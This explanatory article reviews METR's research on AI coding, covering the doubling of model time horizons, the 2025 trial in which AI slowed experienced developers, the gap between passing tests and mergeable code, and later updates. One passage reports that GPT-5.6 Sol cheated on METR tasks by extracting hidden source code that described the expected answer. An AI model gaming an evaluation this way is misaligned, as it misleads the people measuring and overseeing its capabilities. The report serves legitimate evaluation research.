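# METR's coding slowdown and the rapid growth of AI time horizons: can both be right?

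## What did METR's two 2025 studies measure, and where do they seem to conflict?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. In 2025 it published two studies of AI and programming whose results seem to conflict. In March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. The four people who wrote the July paper had also worked on the March one.

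METR ran both studies to help it foresee whether AI would start to accelerate AI research. Much of that research is programming, so AI that made programmers much faster could help build better AI, which could then speed up the work again. In the March study, METR tested what models can do alone, and in the July study it timed people who worked with them.

### The time horizon

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model gets a score. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models fail nearly everything at first and pass nearly everything a few years later, which makes the scores useless for comparing older models with newer ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-authored both studies, explains that the team wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of progress,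 and chose the time a task takes a person.

Kwa and colleagues began with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a tool that simulates financial trades. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores it.

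Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. Rein says they used specialists because people picked at random would never do these tasks in real life, so their times would mean little. For each task, the researchers computed the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow person cannot distort much. They estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks because they had no successful human run to use.

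Then they ran the models on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and marked each run as a success or a failure. Longer tasks turned out to be harder for the models, and success fell fairly steadily with the logarithm of the human time. That regularity is what lets a single number summarize a model. For each one, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds β, which sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the human completion time at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

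If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then has a predicted success rate of 60/75, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task, and 11% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is close to this example. In the March 2025 results, it had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. It could sometimes finish a day's work but was still unreliable on half-hour jobs.

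*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, corrects two common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can run on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

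The doubling time comes from a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope corresponds to one doubling every 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days), or growth of a little over threefold a year. A revised version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days. The series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace.

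The slope is more reliable than any single point on the line. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, which shifts the line upward without making it steeper. If extended forward, the line reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) around the end of the decade. Kwa and colleagues state that this assumes the trend continues and carries over to real work.

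### The randomized trial

Becker and colleagues studied real work by 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, where the code is public and many people maintain it together. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, with strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, ideally in pieces of two hours or less. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Because the tasks were fixed in advance, the researchers could compare how long the same kind of work took under each condition. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI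 can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They used it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the second of which is the model with the one-hour horizon. When a developer finished a task, they submitted a pull request, a proposed change that usually goes to another contributor for review. The recorded time included any fixes the reviewer asked for. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

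The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of 2.0 hours each. To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = a + b·A + d·log F + error

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time per task is then e^b − 1, which came to +19%.

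The equation includes the forecast as a stand-in for task difficulty. The forecast predicts the actual time well, so including it makes the estimate of AI's effect more precise. It also corrects for a chance imbalance, because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder. Developers had expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Comparing average times without this correction gives a slowdown of 34%.

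Developers reported their own times, but most of them also recorded their screens. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' reports, so careless timekeeping does not explain the result. Cheating does not seem to explain it either, since the researchers found AI use in 3 of the 54 recordings they checked from the "AI disallowed" condition.

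The slowdown is well known, but its size is quite uncertain. In a post about a second experiment with newer tools, METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the original slowdown as +2% to +39%, so the data fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a severe one.

The evidence is stronger for the gap between the result and what people expected. Becker and colleagues described the study design in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, asked them to predict the outcome, and offered money for accuracy. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The developers were also wrong, even after they had done the work. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

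| | Change in time per task with AI allowed | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they predicted well which tasks would take longer than others. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at around 0.6 in both conditions.

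METR later said it had considered headlining the developers' misjudgment instead of the slowdown. It reasoned that the evidence for the misjudgment was stronger, because the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from what the developers believed. METR also thought the misjudgment was more likely to hold in other settings. It led with the slowdown partly because that result was in some tension with its own earlier work, and playing it down would have been a disservice to readers.

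Becker and colleagues did not claim that their developers or projects were typical, so the result does not mean that AI fails to speed up most programmers. They thought it was compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in code that the programmer does not know. The trial covered only software work, and it left open whether the next models, or better use of the existing tools, would speed up the same developers on the same projects. In a progress report that summer, METR (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

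### The puzzle

According to METR's measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete on its own about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Many of the tasks in METR's trial with developers took about that long, yet the developers took longer when they could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet or similar models than when they worked without AI. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two findings and offers an initial explanation.

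People understandably expected a speedup. If the model succeeds half the time, and works faster than a person when it does, then trying it first seems likely to save time. The developers were also free to stop using the AI if they noticed it was slowing them down, so the worst outcome should have been no effect.

Still, the two results do not contradict each other. The time horizon measures what a model can do without help on self-contained tasks scored by a program. The trial measured how long people took to finish real changes to large projects, to a standard the project would accept. A model's success rate on the first kind of task does not determine how long people take on the second.

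An hour of work means something different in each study. Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each task, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The developers in the trial already knew their code well. In a small experiment on five tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a similar ratio held in the trial, a task that took a maintainer one hour would count as much longer than an hour on the time-horizon scale, long enough that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would usually fail at it.

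A slowdown is possible even without that difference. Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes by hand, and the AI completes it with probability p. Let c be the minutes the developer spends writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. If a failed attempt is worthless and the developer then starts over, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T. The AI saves time only when c is less than pT. For a one-hour task with a success rate of one half, the developer breaks even when c is 30 minutes. For a two-hour task, where the earlier curve gives a success rate of one third, the break-even point is 40 minutes.

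One of the time-horizon paper's main authors made the same point in clarifications that METR published. An X-hour horizon does not mean that people can delegate every task shorter than X hours to AI, and estimating speedups from horizons requires data on how people spend their time when they work with AI.

If the AI succeeded half the time, the overhead of prompting and checking would have to be about 41 minutes to turn a 60-minute task into a 71-minute one. That is more than two thirds of the time the task takes by hand. Either the developers lost that much time to the AI, or its chance of producing something they could use was well below one half.

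## How can an AI pass hour-long benchmark tasks without saving developers time?

METR's researchers have considered whether the trial understates how much AI can help, benchmarks overstate it, or both. In the AXRP interview, Rein said METR may be somewhat overestimating models because a program scores their work.

In the conference talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) considered whether problems with the trial could explain the slowdown. The developers were paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to hurry, but Becker saw nothing in the screen recordings that convinced him they worked slowly to earn more. They were also paid by the hour for tasks without AI, so this could explain a slowdown only if it affected the AI tasks more. Becker doubted that more practice with the tools would have changed the result, but he did not rule it out. The models may also have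 performed worse in Cursor than in METR's benchmark runs, where METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting strong performance.

### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, using recordings, surveys and interviews. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. The five likely causes are the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's low reliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project.

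The developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down, partly because they thought it was saving them time.

The developers' knowledge made AI less useful. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of tasks and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. It helped more on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, using a feature of the version-control tool Git for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Much of what the developers knew was also not written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd compatibility problem, which the model had no information about.

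Developers said AI did worse in large and complex code, where it sometimes made strange edits in unrelated places, which took time to find and undo. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, 56% often had to make major changes, and 75% read every line. One lost at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before throwing the result away and doing the work by hand.

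Becker and colleagues call this evidence speculative because the trial had too few tasks to separate one cause from another. They also could not settle whether the developers were slower because they were bad at using AI, a popular explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial had a similar slowdown, and developers did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might have made it attractive even when it was slower.

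### Why a 50% success rate can be too low

If a model is right half the time and the developer can't tell which half, the developer has to check everything. Becker suggests that AI output might need to be correct 95–99% of the time before people could accept it without much checking. That range is a guess, since the trial did not measure a threshold. In its clarifications about time horizons, METR (2026) gives a similar figure of 98% or more for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

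A model with a one-hour time horizon is highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Under the simplified formula p = h/(h + t), it reaches 95% success on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. The 99% figure is only a rough estimate, because METR's benchmark is too small to measure success rates that high. But the three-minute figure fits Becker's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on nearly all tasks of up to about four minutes. For a task that short, writing the request can use up much of the time the AI would save.

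Longer time horizons do not proportionally reduce the work of fixing an AI's failures. METR points out that if an AI needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each will take more work to fix.

Splitting a job between a developer and an AI creates extra work. Becker imagines a job with two parts, A and B, where the AI is faster at A but cannot do B. If B depends on knowing how A was done, a developer who delegates A must study the AI's solution before starting B, so doing both parts by hand can be quicker.

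### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

The benchmarks are also limited in what they count as success. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said many readers took the time-horizon trend to cover all tasks, when it covers only software tasks that a program can score. This algorithmic scoring takes little effort and is repeatable. It usually means running tests that check whether the code behaves correctly, but those tests can't easily measure whether the documentation is clear or whether the next programmer can follow the code. A person can judge both by reviewing the whole change, which METR calls holistic review.

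AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which is a reason to expect better performance under algorithmic scoring. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A program that can score a benchmark task can also assign these rewards, so models get a lot of practice at this kind of task.

METR compared the two kinds of scoring in August 2025, using 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript project with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python project with 100,000. The tasks had taken the developers 1.3 hours on average, with a range of 20 minutes to four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task alone, with basic tools for searching and editing files and running commands. The researchers then ran the human developer's tests for that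 task, which the agent had not seen. They threw out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval: 19% to 57%). The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, each from a different task, to judge whether the project could merge the pull request without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was mergeable, though four had passed the tests.

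| Problem found in review | 11 PRs that failed the tests | 4 PRs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji or accented letter into its component codes. Its function worked as well as the human-written one and passed every test. But it was wordier, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer thought it needed another 15 minutes of work.

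The researchers estimated that an average pull request would take 42 minutes to bring up to standard. For those that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

METR lists several reasons not to generalize too far. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software. The researchers chose tasks that came with good tests, and such tasks may be unusually well defined. They also made little effort to improve the model's performance, and think project-specific instructions with good examples might narrow the gap. Their instructions did not mention documentation. The researchers did tell the agent to run the project's own style checks, but 11 of the 15 pull requests still had formatting, style or type errors.

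The 38% success rate is close to what the time horizon predicts. For a 78-minute task, the simplified formula gives a model with a one-hour horizon a 43% chance of success. METR concludes that the core programming in these tasks was no harder than in benchmark tasks that take people about an hour. This weakens one possible explanation, that an hour of a maintainer's work equals many hours on the benchmark's scale. If outsiders needed five times as long as the maintainers, the average task would count as 6.5 hours, and the predicted success rate would fall to 13%, below the confidence interval. Claude wrote working code about as often as its benchmark results suggest, but it did not do the other work the tasks required.

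### Is the repair work enough to explain the slowdown?

The average task took 78 minutes by hand. If a developer could start from the agent's pull request and repair it in 42 minutes, AI would save 36 minutes, even though none of the pull requests was mergeable. With a 19% slowdown, the task would take 93 minutes, so the developer would have to spend about 51 minutes on prompting, waiting and review, on top of the repairs. The gap between passing tests and being mergeable therefore does not explain the slowdown by itself.

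This arithmetic is only an illustration. The agent in the follow-up worked alone, while developers in the trial went back and forth with the AI and wrote much of the code themselves. The repair times are rough guesses by reviewers who were not the projects' developers. The guesses may also be too low, because the reviewers could compare each pull request with a finished human solution, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have.

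The trial's recordings also don't fit the idea that developers hand over a task and then repair the result. Becker and colleagues found that, with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, which together come to about 12 minutes of a 93-minute task. Prompting took additional time, and developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than without AI. Some of the extra time may have been recorded as ordinary coding and debugging, for instance when a developer had to start again after a failed attempt with AI.

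### What maintainers accept

The August follow-up was small and tested one model, and METR's own staff judged the code. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, judged the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes for 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the issues. The code came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had passed the benchmark's tests.

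Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each pull request. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, and METR used that figure as the baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the solutions than when automated tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR had told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a problem in nearly every pull request in the August follow-up. The changes were also much smaller,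 with human versions averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in August, which may partly explain why maintainers accepted some of the AI's work.

METR also converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons. These are much shorter than the ones METR usually reports for the same models. They are also less reliable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the benchmark gives only rough time ranges for them.

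| Model, in order of release | 50% horizon, automated tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is steady, usable work improves about as fast as benchmark scores but reaches each level later, whereas a growing gap would mean that benchmarks also exaggerate the speed of progress. METR's best estimate is that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

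The result also depends heavily on which data are included. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the estimate had the opposite sign. METR considers it well established that the gap exists, but thinks the evidence that it is growing is weak.

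### How much of the gap is real?

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

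OpenAI picked problems that the model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

Flaws like these could make METR's gap look too large, since METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such solutions to 27 issues. They would have accepted a solution for only one issue, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. The sample was small and not random, but wrongly rejected code would have to be far more common than this to close the 24-point gap.

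Tests can be too lenient as well. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its later audit, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tasks have overly strict tests, and others have tests so lax that an incomplete solution can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A stronger objection is that the agents had only one attempt. A human contributor usually revises the code after a reviewer comments on it, but the agents got no such feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models can't write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems.

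Feedback takes time, though, because someone has to read the code, notice that the documentation is missing, ask for it and read the result. An agent that needs three rounds of this to produce a mergeable change may well be able to do the task and still save its user no time. In its study, METR judged finished code and did not time the feedback process. It suggests that a future study compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change.

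## Do the slowdown and the time-horizon trend still hold?

METR measured the slowdown with the AI tools of early 2025. Newer tools probably speed developers up instead, though METR's later experiment could not reliably measure by how much. The time-horizon trend has continued, with growth faster than the original seven-month doubling time implied.

### The second experiment

METR (2026) reports results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used the latest tools. By then, more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a coding task largely on their own. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the original trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, the developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. METR collected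 data on more than 800 tasks, over three times as many as in the original trial.

| | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

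The slowdown seems to have turned into a speedup, but both new intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish a speedup. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

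Holding back even a few such tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer holds back one task in five, and AI would save half the time on those tasks but saves only 4% on the tasks submitted. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the saving across all of them is 13%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI is too short, which again makes the speedup look smaller than it is.

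Agents made time harder to record. A developer may give an agent a task, work on something else for half an hour, and spend five minutes checking the result. It isn't obvious whether that task took five minutes or 35. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

METR's view that the figures understate the speedup depends on developers knowing roughly which tasks AI speeds up. METR acknowledges that developers' estimates can be unreliable, as they were in the original trial, and calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. Still, the results would overstate the speedup only if developers were wrong about which tasks gain the most, as well as about how much they gain.

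METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. METR has considered running shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Assigning developers this way would stop them from picking tasks to suit the experiment, but would probably drive away more of those who dislike working without AI.

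In February 2026, METR also published an exploratory analysis that used transcripts of coding agents' work to estimate time savings. Transcripts record real work, so nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But they only cover tasks that people chose to give to an agent, which is another selection effect.

### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and separately about the value of their work. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

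The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the median gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. By comparison, METR's returning developers took 18% less time, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered newer tools and a different group of people, so some of this difference could be real.

The respondents may also have overestimated the gains. Looking back, they put the increase in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The original trial was running then, and the developers in it overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

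The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and METR recruited others through its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgment and adjusted for it. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

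METR nevertheless considers the average answers plausible. Together with the second experiment, the survey makes it likely that AI sped up many developers by early 2026. Neither source shows whether the typical gain was closer to 20% or 200%.

### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026, METR revised its time-horizon benchmark, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for GPT-5, for instance, rose by 55%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

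A few weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, whose horizon it now puts at 11 hours 59 minutes. That figure includes METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The benchmark was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

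Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to estimate one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

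In November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold in the original study.

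| Model | First METR estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

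The first three rows give the January 2026 estimates, before the correction. The last row comes from the newer set of tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but growth has clearly sped up. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. To reach 40 hours by then, it would have to double every 3.8 months.

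Forecasters who followed the trend closely were also too cautious. In mid-January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

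### How wrong could the estimates be?

The most obvious weakness of the time-horizon trend is the small number of long tasks behind it. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

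METR later checked whether its public tasks were inflating its results. For most models, leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning optimization tasks, which the model is particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

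Other evidence of progress does not depend on the exact horizon. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as eight hours could take two. Many of the longest tasks probably have listed times that are too high, since overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to be among the longest. METR's rough correction for these errors lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR can't rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

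Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's standard curve treats such failures as almost impossible for a strong model. A few of them flatten the fitted curve, which can raise the 50% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

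The 80% horizon is more relevant to whether people can rely on a model, but it is even harder to estimate. METR's standard curve gives about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's alternative curves up to double recent models' 80% horizons, but Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and Moss argues that much harder tasks of the same length lower the success rate more than easier ones raise it.

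### Why the growth rate is more certain

Most of these errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

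If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months, and a tenfold error shifts it by a year. Moss expects the problem with 80% horizons to shift the date by about a year at most.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon is growing faster than the graph shows. The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

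*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines whether a tenfold increase in the horizon always means the same amount of progress. It uses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and compares this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

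This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the new curves are almost the same as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's overall ability without using minutes as the unit, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours the benchmark covered. A doubling from 40 to 80 hours could therefore be a larger or smaller step than earlier doublings.

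### Does the trend apply to work that needs judgment?

A stable doubling time on METR's tasks does not show that AI is improving as fast at other work. Defenders of the trend often cite similar exponential growth on other benchmarks. A critic replying to readers of the AI publication Transformer objected that those benchmarks have the same problems as METR's. Many also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans would take, and AI companies train their models to do well on them, so their agreement with METR's trend is weaker evidence than it seems.

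The time a task takes people is not always a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that it predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but that METR found only a weak relationship on tasks about understanding videos. Other researchers also found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relationship is weak, a time horizon is of little use for predicting which tasks a model can do.

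METR has started to test work that a program cannot score. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and one of the five tasks used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

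The weak results fit how companies train models. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's trend suggests.

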